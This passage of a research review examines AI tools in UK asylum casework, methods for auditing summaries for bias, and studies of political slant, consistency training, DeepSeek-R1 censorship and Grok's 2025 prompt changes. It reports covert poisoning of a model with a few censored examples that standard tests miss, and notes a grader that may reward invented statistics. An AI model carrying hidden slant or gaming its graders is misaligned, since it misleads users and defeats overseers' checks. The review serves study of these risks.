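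The pilot offers even less evidence about unequal treatment. For the interview tool, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups for the most common nationality. It acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test all characteristics fully. If that nationality made up a quarter of the cases and about half its applicants normally received asylum, the pilot could reliably have detected only a change of about 32 percentage points or more in the success rate.

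To detect unequal treatment, testers need to know whether the tool changes the chances of, say, Eritreans more than those of Iranians. This requires enough cases from both groups, with and without the tool. Even a precise result for one nationality is not enough, because a tool that lowered everyone's chances by 5 percentage points would be harmful but would still treat the groups equally.

For the policy tool, the Home Office reports that outcomes were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming, but again without the figures.

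The most important missing result is how the flawed summaries were distributed among applicants. An overall rate of 9% could mean 9% for everyone, or 6% for three quarters of applicants and 18% for the rest. Open Rights Group notes that the distribution by nationality, language and case complexity is unknown. Publishing it would have helped only a little, because 9% of some 330 summaries is about 30, too few to divide among many nationalities.

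There are reasons to expect errors in AI summaries to affect some groups of asylum seekers more than others. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion by three barristers, cites research showing that models give less weight to the middle of a long text, handle ambiguity and implied meaning poorly, and are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. A person who mentions the decisive event halfway through a long interview, or only hints at it, could therefore get a worse summary than one who states it at the start. If such accounts are more common in some groups, the tool will disadvantage those groups even if it doesn't react to their nationality. The research doesn't show that this happens with the Home Office's tool.

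Some of the survey results that critics cite are based on few responses. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the tools' output, but only 26 people answered that survey, which was about the interview tool, so the figure represents about six officials. The 5% who were not confident in the policy tool were about two people out of 39. These opinions can't replace a count of errors, as the barristers also argue about the policy tool, whose error rate the Home Office didn't measure in the pilot.

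A fair test would also measure how often officials miss something when they read a 50-page transcript without help. If they overlook important facts in 15% of cases, a tool that does so in 9% could be an improvement. The Home Office's evaluation doesn't include this comparison, so readers can't tell from the 9% figure whether the tool makes more mistakes than people do.

### "Officials decide"

The Home Office's main defence is that neither tool makes decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that trained caseworkers decide and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". In a second answer to Parliament, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) said that officials must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Quality checks also cover whether officials considered every document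 submitted in support.

If officials follow this rule, they will catch many errors. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires officials to check the summary against the transcript. This doesn't contradict the minister, because an official can read both documents without comparing them. The pilot's summaries made comparison difficult because they didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot simple.

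The barristers doubt that officials can save much time if they read everything. They suspect that many will rely on the summary instead, especially under pressure, and cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. But the time saved doesn't prove that officials skip the evidence. Some may have read the transcript earlier and need only a reminder, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. An audit trail showing which documents officials opened, and for how long, would provide better evidence, and the barristers recommend one.

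In the pilot, the Home Office interviewed 11 officials who had used the summaries, and none thought that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no effect, because the autocomplete experiments described earlier suggest that people often don't notice such influence.

*СМИ* (2026), Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's summary of a Guardian report, reports that British authorities refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and child on the basis of a document that AI had invented. The case suggests that officials can miss an invented source, but it isn't clear which AI tool was involved, so the error can't be attributed to either of the Home Office's tools.

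### What the 2026 legal opinion adds

Open Rights Group, a critic of the tools, commissioned the opinion and published it in March 2026. It is legal advice, not a court ruling. The barristers' arguments don't all depend on the same facts.

The barristers' strongest argument is about fairness. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses AI on their interviews, and applicants don't see the summaries before a decision. The barristers conclude that this is likely to be unlawful, because the consequences of a mistake are so serious and the applicant is well placed to correct it. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants may correct the record of their interview but not the summary. The fairness argument would apply even if the error rate were low.

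Other arguments depend more on how officials use the tools. A decision may be unlawful if the official relies on a summary that omits relevant evidence or gets an important fact wrong. The barristers call this a significant risk. They also argue that the Home Office must take reasonable steps to find out how accurate the tools are and whether they discriminate. They consider it unacceptable to introduce the tools when the department knew its testing for bias was incomplete.

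The Home Office says it has completed equality impact assessments, which examine how a policy affects different groups, and that they show it has met its duty under equality law. But it hasn't published them. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers argue that the department therefore can't demonstrate that it has met the duty. Nobody outside the department can check whether the assessments examined errors by nationality or language.

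### The tools in everyday use

The Home Office gave the policy tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the interview tool followed on 27 April 2026. Between April and July, Home Office experts checked 203 interview summaries. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed a first assessment. The experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the 203. Open Rights Group concludes that both rates are significantly higher than the 9% in the pilot.

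The summaries may have become worse, but the comparison isn't reliable. The Home Office hasn't published its marking rules, and asylum experts may apply stricter standards than the technical specialists who checked the pilot. If the 203 were a random sample, the margin of error is about 6 points either way for the 22% and 5 points for the 15%, so the 15% is barely distinguishable from the pilot's 9%.

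Open Rights Group also objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate seems high, since 62,171 cases in total were awaiting a first decision at the end of September 2025. But even if the true number were a third of the estimate, the experts would have checked less than 1% of cases. Checking a small share can still give a good estimate of the overall error rate, because precision depends mainly on how many summaries are checked. However, it can't protect applicants as the pilot did, when specialists checked every summary.

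The sample is too small to compare many nationalities. The experts would need about 250 summaries from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 15% and 25%.

The policy tool gets less scrutiny. In April, Norris told Parliament that expert testing was continuing. By August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to EIN.

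It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group found that the average monthly number of first decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026 compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures show that saving minutes on a task need not shorten a wait of weeks or months, but they don't show that the tools slow officials down, because changes in staffing, policy or the kinds of cases could explain the delays.

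As of October 2026, both tools were still in use and the Home Office had no plans for an independent audit. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the department, had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspector had already found one tool's effectiveness and reliability to be "varied", and that the Home Office had promised to publish updated evaluations. The legal opinion could help applicants challenge decisions, but no court appears to have ruled on either tool.

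### How to audit a summary

Summaries are easier to audit than asylum decisions because a tester can check a summary against the transcript, whereas there may be no agreed answer to whether someone should receive asylum.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes an identity swap for this task. The paper labels its results "illustrative placeholders", so only the design is useful. A model receives a short case file about a 34-year-old applicant who lost a job and was harassed after a public dispute with a local official. The applicant reports no physical violence and has a termination letter and two sworn statements. The file also says that the applicant used an interpreter and applied on time. The model must write a neutral summary of at most 100 words for the official who will decide the case.

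Only the applicant's name changes between versions of the file, to suggest a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular background. The model summarises each version five times. Religion shouldn't affect the summaries, because the claim is about a dispute with an official, but it would matter in a claim about religious persecution.

Mohammad and Sheikh's design has no rule for scoring summaries. They treat any difference in tone or emphasis as a sign of bias, but two graders could disagree about tone. A better method is to list the important facts before the test and count how many each summary keeps.

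The first reads: "The applicant lost a job and was harassed after a public dispute with a local official. A termination letter and two affidavits support the account. The applicant reports no physical violence and applied on time."

The second reads: "The applicant alleges problems at work after a dispute with an official. No physical violence was reported. An interpreter was used."

The file supports every statement in the second summary, but the summary omits the harassment, the documents and the timely application, while keeping the fact that most weakens the claim. If the list has four facts that support the claim (those three and the lost job), the first summary keeps all four and the second keeps at most one. The tester should score facts that weaken the claim separately, because a summary that omitted them would also mislead the official.

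Testers should hide which version each summary came from when a person or model scores it. They can do this by replacing the applicant's name with a neutral label before scoring.

### A fair coin scores 50 points

MIRAGE's main measure is the average absolute difference between the scores for two versions of a case:

Δ = 100 × average of |s_Muslim − s_control|,

where each score s runs from 0 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable). Ignoring the sign causes a problem, because random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

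Suppose a model ignores the file and scores each version 1 or 0 by a separate toss of a fair coin. It favours nobody, and the four possible pairs of scores are equally likely.

| Muslim version | Christian version | Absolute difference | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **50** | **0** |

A model that decides by coin toss gets 50 points for bias on the absolute measure. A model that always gives the Christian 0.55 and the Muslim 0.45 gets only 10, even though it discriminates and the coin toss does not. The signed difference, which is the Muslim's score minus the Christian's, is 0 for the coin toss and −10 for the biased model. Mohammad and Sheikh plan to report the signed difference as well, but it should be the main result.

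Repeated runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a tester averages five coin tosses for each version before taking the absolute difference, the fair coin still scores about 25 points. With 100 tosses each, it scores about 6. The signed difference averages zero with any number of runs, and more runs make it more precise. With 200 case files and five runs of each version, its margin of error for the coin would be about 4 points either way.

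As in the invented sentencing example, opposite biases can cancel out in the signed difference. A model might write worse summaries for Muslims who fear the police and better ones for Muslims who fear their families. To detect this, testers can have the model summarise the same unchanged file many times and measure how much the scores vary by chance. If the scores for the Muslim and Christian versions differ by more than that, the name affects the summaries in some cases, even if the average difference is zero.

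An identity swap can detect only some of the ways the Home Office's tool might treat applicants unequally, because it keeps the transcript the same. Real applicants from different countries tell their stories differently and speak through different interpreters. Changing the name might have no effect on the model's output, but the model could still make more mistakes with some groups' transcripts. To find out, evaluators need to run the tool on real transcripts and count its errors separately by nationality, interview language and type of claim.

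Where an agency gives a model untranslated testimony, testers should vary the language too. In an example from *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 rated Tsinghua University 7 out of 10 in English and 10 out of 10 in Chinese. The model is old and the test concerned places rather than people, but the language effects described earlier also suggest that a model's judgments can change with the language.

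Outsiders can run only part of such an audit. Illingworth reconstructed the prompt that the Home Office refused to publish, sat a mock interview and ran the prompt 100 times to see how the output varied. A reconstruction can show what kinds of errors are possible, but the real tool may behave differently. The Home Office has the actual prompt and transcripts, so it could measure the errors directly.

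A slanted summary might not change a decision if the official reads the transcript carefully. Mohammad and Sheikh assume that such summaries will change decisions, while the Home Office assumes they won't. An experiment could test this by giving officials closed cases with the names removed and randomly assigning them an accurate summary, a flawed one or none. Comparing decisions made with an accurate summary to those made with none would show whether the tool helps, and comparing decisions made with accurate and flawed summaries would show how often officials catch its mistakes.

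## Can further training remove political slant, and what is lost?

Further training can make a model treat left and right much more alike, at least on tests that resemble the training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,000 training prompts raised a small model's score for balanced framing from 21% to 62%, above every commercial model in the comparison. It doesn't test whether the model stayed as accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 may have become less accurate when another company retrained it to remove Chinese state censorship. Developers can also use these methods to add slant.

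### Where slant comes from

Researchers can look for slant in a model's training text only if the developer publishes it, and few developers do. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six published datasets used to train three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

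| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text (four datasets) | 3.1–4.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Example answers for fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers for fine-tuning | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

The fine-tuning data contained less political text than the original training data, but that text leaned more heavily to the left. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be even higher, because in a check on news articles the classifiers correctly identified only 59% of the left-leaning ones, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones.

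The researchers also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers. In all six datasets, more documents opposed a restrictive migration policy than supported one, and most of the models opposed it too. On law and order, both the data and the answers mostly showed little preference. The average correlation between data and answers was 0.88.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Any dataset and any model that both lean left will tend to support a bigger welfare state and oppose restricting migration, and that alone produces a high correlation across the eight issues. The four collections of original text also resemble one another closely (0.96), so a model's answers would probably match another model's training text almost as well as the model's own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show causation.

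OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before fine-tuning. Hagendorff (2025) argues instead, in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, that the lean appears to enter during fine-tuning. Both stages may contribute, with the pretraining text setting the direction and fine-tuning usually strengthening it. This would also fit Faulborn and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models lean further left. However, *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning had a small or moderate effect on most political questions but reversed the model's lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

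Reward models can add a slant of their own, because developers usually build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two of them, one built on each, came from the same developer and were trained on the same human preferences. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Love and freedom aren't party positions, but the result suggests that a politically balanced set of preferences won't guarantee a balanced reward model.

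Some slant is deliberate. Hagendorff cites Meta's stated goal of removing a left lean from Llama and xAI's aim of making Grok an "anti-woke" alternative. Either company could overshoot its target, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing a correction from a new slant.

### Does training for truth push a model to the left?

Fine-tuning usually aims to make a model helpful, harmless and truthful at once. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate truthfulness. They trained 12 reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of Pythia and four datasets covering common sense, science, facts from Wikipedia and questions that tend to elicit false answers. They removed the few political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others.

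The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each pair containing a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 cases the left-wing statements got the higher average score, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, which other developers trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the general lean plus the published effect for that topic. A negative number means left-wing statements scored higher. The columns use different models and scales, so only the signs can be compared across them.

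| Topic | Trained on truth | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The reward models trained on truth favoured right-wing statements about the death penalty, while those trained on preferences favoured left-wing ones. Training for truth therefore probably does not explain why the models in IssueBench wrote against the death penalty.

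Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true statements merely resembled left-wing ones in style. A simple model based only on short sequences of words showed a similar lean on the common-sense facts, which language models had written, but not on the other three sets. Style may therefore explain part of the result.

The lean could also come from Pythia itself. All 12 reward models started from it, and Ceron and colleagues found about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in its training text. Christian and colleagues later found that reward models inherit values, which makes this explanation more plausible, although they didn't repeat the truthfulness experiment. Fulay and colleagues didn't compare their models with Pythia models trained for some other aim, and they leave open whether training for truth causes more bias than other training does.

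Hagendorff goes much further and argues that an honest and harmless model must lean left. An honest model follows the best evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject the evidence on climate change and vaccines. A harmless model avoids injury and unfairness, which he considers mainly liberal concerns, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity. He concludes that researchers who treat the left lean as a defect are in effect arguing against honest and harmless models.

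He is right about questions with a well-supported answer, where giving both sides equal weight would be less honest. But evidence can't settle how many migrants a country should admit, and the reward models trained on truthfulness leaned right on taxation and the death penalty. Harm avoidance doesn't clearly favour one side either. Supporters of long prison sentences want to protect victims and opponents want to protect prisoners, so a developer has to decide which harms count and how much.

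### Training on examples and on character traits

The simplest way to correct a slant is to collect answers that treat both sides fairly and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. The developer hopes the model will then also treat both sides fairly on topics the examples didn't cover.

The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Phan and colleagues cite work by David Rozado in which a small amount of fine-tuning could move models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that fine-tuning changed models' scores, but whether the training data was political made no particular difference. A developer who sees a model move to the centre after training on balanced examples should therefore check whether the same amount of non-political training would also have moved it.

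Character training rewards a described trait instead of supplying example answers. Anthropic writes traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely, to bring Claude's answers closer to them. It has trained models on such traits since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss perspectives on abortion, gun control or immigration without giving an opinion. A third is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", an exception to Hagendorff's claim that developers leave tradition out.

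These traits can conflict with other aims. One trait is that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives, and that Claude should present objective data instead. If a user believes something false, a model could follow this trait by giving the right figure without pointing out that it contradicts the user's belief. This could lose a benefit found in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where talking with a model reduced people's economic misconceptions.

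Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't compare Claude with and without it. Claude's high scores for even-handedness don't measure the effect of the process alone, because they also reflect Claude's system prompt.

### Covert bias in paired answers

Phan and colleagues train for balance more directly. They define covert political bias as treating counterpart topics from opposing sides differently without openly taking a side. They call this manipulation, although they didn't measure whether it changes anyone's opinion. They list 38 techniques in seven categories, including one-sided selection of facts, loaded words, and scrutiny of only one side's claims. Each may be defensible in a single answer, so they use paired prompts.

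For example, when asked to criticise Islam, GPT-5.5 declined to make a blanket attack and criticised particular laws and movements instead. When then asked to criticise Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms and blamed the religion and its institutions for them.

The test has 50 pairs of topics, such as immigration reform and border security, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each topic is, using five templates that produce 1,000 pairs of requests. A grader compares the two answers in each pair and marks them as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Sentiment Consistency is the average of these marks, as a percentage. A separate grader marks each answer as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and Helpfulness Consistency is the average of those marks.

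The second name is misleading because that score doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped with every request.

Some pairs are also poor matches. The researchers treat "systemic racism" as a left-wing topic and pair it with "rugged individualism", so one request asks the model to describe how good systemic racism is. But people on the left use the term to condemn something. A fair model should answer the two requests differently, but the grader could count the difference as bias. This affects only one pair in 50, but "Black Lives Matter" and "All Lives Matter", or the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, aren't exact counterparts either.

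### How the reward works

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They selected about 500 topics with a clear left-right divide from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. They turned these into 500 open requests ("Tell me about X") and 500 one-sided ones ("Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is"). During training, the model wrote several answers to each request, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them, and the model was adjusted to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

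For open requests, Gemini first writes two reference answers, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. It then places the model's answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). It also scores helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward is

reward = framing points × helpfulness points.

A score of 3, the middle of the scale, gets 4 framing points, a score of 2 or 4 gets 2, and a score of 1 or 5 gets 1. Helpfulness scores of 0, 1 and 2 get 0, 1 and 3 points, respectively. The answers below are invented responses to the request "Tell me about border security".

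| Answer | Framing points | Helpfulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and balanced | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Detailed, with a slight slant | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| "This is a complex issue and people disagree" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Detailed, with a strong slant | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Garbled text | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If only framing counted, the vague answer would get 4 points, as many as the best one. A model could then appear perfectly balanced by giving the same empty reply about border security and immigration reform. Multiplying by helpfulness reduces the vague answer's score to a third of the best one's, but it still scores higher than a detailed answer with a strong slant.

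The reward for one-sided requests further discourages bland answers. Gemini scores these answers from 0 to 5 for helpfulness only, and the reward rises from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a full answer. Suppose the model gets two requests, one to explain the benefits of stricter border controls and one to explain the benefits of looser ones. Refusing both earns an average of −4, answering one fully and refusing the other earns −1, and answering both fully earns +2. A half-hearted answer with a score of 3 earns −0.5, so two equally half-hearted answers earn less than two full ones.

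The training pushes each answer towards a fixed target and, despite the method's name, never compares the two answers. The researchers expect this to make the answers consistent. The result therefore depends on the reference answers. If Gemini's hidden right-wing spin were milder than its left-wing spin, the midpoint would be too far left, and the model would learn to treat slanted answers as balanced. In an audit, 98% of Gemini's pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 45% of GPT-5.5's, but the auditor was also a language model.

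### Results before and after

GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training, graded the final test.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The improvement is large, but the trained model is still far from consistent. If slight bias earns half marks, as the three-point scale suggests, a model that showed slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

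The trained model also had the best average when Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek did the grading, so its lead doesn't depend on one grader. The order of the commercial models depends more on the grader. Among the six that all four graders assessed, GPT-5.5 came first when it graded itself and fourth with each of the other three graders.

The trained model had an advantage in the comparison with commercial models because one of the five test templates, "Tell me how good X is", was also used in training. Other tests are therefore more informative. On the paired requests that Anthropic published, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. The researchers also had Qwen choose between US policies and placed it on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden scored −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still leaned left, but less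 than before.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the training preserves helpfulness, but they measured this only on political requests and report no tests of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge. The helpfulness grader in the final test was instructed to reward specific evidence and persuasive writing, but not to check whether the evidence was true. If the grader used in training also lacked that instruction, the model could have received higher rewards for inventing statistics.

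### Does political training also reduce unequal treatment?

No study seems to have shown that training on political issues makes a model treat defendants or asylum seekers more equally. The nearest evidence comes from another of Phan and colleagues' tests, in which Qwen had to choose between outcomes for different numbers of people from different groups. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how many lives in one group the model treats as equal to one life in a reference group. They measured the distance from equality as

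distance = average of |log₁₀ r|,

where r is the exchange rate between lives in a group and lives in the reference group. Equal treatment gives r = 1 and a distance of zero. The table converts the distances into typical ratios, so 10 means that the model values one life about ten times as much as another.

| Groups | Reference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 38 | 3.3 |
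| Political orientation | Moderates | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Before training, Qwen's answers implied a lower value for the lives of every other racial group than for those of White people. After training, the gaps were much smaller, even though the training prompts didn't involve comparing lives.

This is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one model and didn't compare it with one given the same amount of unrelated training. Choosing between lives is also very different from sentencing someone or summarising an interview. Sun and colleagues' mock-jury study showed that direct comparisons can miss a bias that affects separate judgements. A direct test would repeat an identity swap on court or asylum files before and after the political training.

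### Removing censorship from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, gave standard pro-government answers or refusals on many subjects that are sensitive in China. Anyone can download the model and run it without DeepSeek's website. If a downloaded copy still withholds an answer, the restriction must be in the model rather than the application.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models didn't treat as unsafe. About 97% of the censored answers were statements of praise or official policy and 3% were open refusals, so a test that counted refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. When the researchers asked new questions on 96 topics, R1 censored every answer on 66 of them. The censorship rate for the original questions fell to 81% when they were translated into Korean and to 61%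 in Farsi. R1 showed no censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles.

The web applications add a further layer of restrictions. Naseh and colleagues found that they blocked many questions that the downloaded models answered. The contrast was clearest for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves but was much stricter on its official website. The researchers couldn't determine how the added layer works. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that for models nobody can download, outsiders can't separate the application's restrictions from the model's own at all.

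In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. According to eWeek, the company said it couldn't use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". It identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity reports in *R1 1776* that it tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using both people and language models as judges, and that the retrained model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

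In their own test, Naseh and colleagues found none of R1's censorship patterns in R1 1776's answers to the 10,030 questions, but those answers may have been less accurate. The researchers had found a way to make the original R1 answer most of the censored questions, so they could compare both models' answers to 600 of them. OpenAI's o3 judged R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 58%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

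Both margins are too large to be chance, but they don't measure how many answers were wrong, and no person checked the verdicts. They do show that Perplexity's tests weren't enough, because a model can keep its mathematical ability while losing accuracy on the topics it was retrained to discuss.

The retrained model's answers may also have their own slant. In 70% of cases, GPT-4.1 rated R1's answers as closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini than R1 1776's answers were. The researchers treated o3-mini as relatively unbiased on China, which is debatable, so the result is better evidence of a difference between the models than of bias.

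### What else neutrality may cost

False balance is a risk whenever the reward is highest at a midpoint between left and right. Phan and colleagues reduced this risk by telling Gemini not to make incorrect claims in either reference answer and by dropping scientific topics without a policy side. But two error-free answers on climate policy can still differ in how much space they give to doubts about the science, and an answer halfway between them would give those doubts more weight than the evidence supports. The researchers point out that the midpoint on an issue needn't be the consensus position. They suggest aiming instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, an idea close to the deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench*. They expect their training to leave consensus positions intact but didn't test this.

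Blandness seems easier to avoid. After consistency training, Qwen was more helpful, refused less, and mentioned opposing views in 43% of its answers, up from 39%. However, all of these scores came from language models, and ordinary readers might find the answers duller than the scores suggest.

Training may also make a model accommodate its users more. For half of its prompts, the consistency training rewards a committed answer to a one-sided request, whichever side the request favours. This is useful for someone preparing for a debate, but a user who asks how bad immigration is may sincerely want to know, and the trained model would probably argue that it is bad without questioning the premise. Phan and colleagues recognise this danger and use the open requests to counter it. They didn't test whether the model's answers change when users mention their politics, a situation in which Törnberg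 and Schimmel found large shifts.

### Adding slant with the same methods

Naseh and colleagues also showed that a model can be censored with very little training. They added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The retrained model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science stayed roughly the same, so standard ability tests would not have revealed the change. Some censorship also spread to other sensitive topics.

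A developer can also openly train a model to have a slant. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give answers consistent with mainstream Chinese values on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. One language model wrote provocative questions, another answered them from the desired point of view, and a third removed evasive or unsuitable answers. This produced 64,238 training examples.

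The scoring rule resembles the one for political consistency but has a different target. Phan and colleagues give the most framing points to an answer in the middle, while Gao and colleagues give a neutral answer 3 out of 5 and an answer written fully from China's perspective 5. With Gao and colleagues' training, a Qwen model's average score rose from 3.31 to 4.87 in English and from 4.21 to 4.86 in Chinese. The untrained version of the same model did the scoring, though it had agreed closely with human graders in a check.

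Both teams describe their goal as consistency and the opposite result as bias. A higher score after training shows that a model has moved closer to its developer's target, so a claim of neutrality means little unless the developer also publishes the scoring rule and the examples.

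## What do instructions, refusals and output filters correct, and what do they break?

A company can change a chatbot's political answers without retraining the model by rewriting its system prompt, making it refuse certain topics, or checking its answers before users see them. Instructions to be neutral make answers seem more balanced, but in 2025 changes to Grok's instructions twice led it to post extremist claims. Refusals prevent some errors but also withhold correct answers. An output filter flags many more sound answers than slanted ones when slanted answers are rare, and it can't detect unequal treatment.

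### Where each correction acts

| | System prompt | Refusal rule | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | On the text the model reads before it answers | Usually on the user's question | On the finished answer |
| How fast a company can change it | Within minutes | Within minutes, unless training built the refusal into the model | Within minutes for the threshold, longer for a new classifier |
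| Who can see it | The company, and everyone else if it publishes the prompt | Users see the refusal but not the rule | Users may see that an answer has disappeared, but not why |

Instructions, refusals and output filters overlap in practice. A company can write a refusal rule into the system prompt, or run a separate program that intercepts certain questions before they reach the model. Developers also train models to decline some requests.

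### Do instructions improve balance?

The system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app tells the model not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. The company reports that the prompt can make a "substantial difference" but isn't foolproof. It doesn't give scores with and without the prompt, so the size of the difference is unknown.

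Better evidence comes from an experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which readers saw less slant after the researchers told models to be neutral. Harrison reports that one of Google's models, after being told to be neutral, gave strong arguments from both sides on the death penalty and concluded that the states remained divided. Hall warns that such answers may reinforce the status quo. An answer that concludes only that the states disagree gives readers no reason to change any state's law.

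An instruction to be neutral may also change a model's tone more than its position, as it did when Debevc and colleagues told a Gemma model to answer as a centrist.

Instructions that have nothing to do with politics can make a model's answers less balanced. The Washington Post's 30-word limit made GPT-5.5 much more one-sided, so a company that adds "keep answers short" to its system prompt should run its bias tests again.

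A company's prompt also covers only its own app. Developers who build on Claude can write their own instructions and have the model reflect their values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so a good score for the Claude app doesn't carry over to a legal research tool or a campaign website that uses the same model.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok answered a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics, then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers. SpaceDaily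 reports that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

The baseball reply shows why political instructions in a system prompt are risky. The model processes the prompt with every message, so an instruction about one country can affect a conversation about anything. A developer who had tested the new prompt only with questions about South Africa would have missed the problem.

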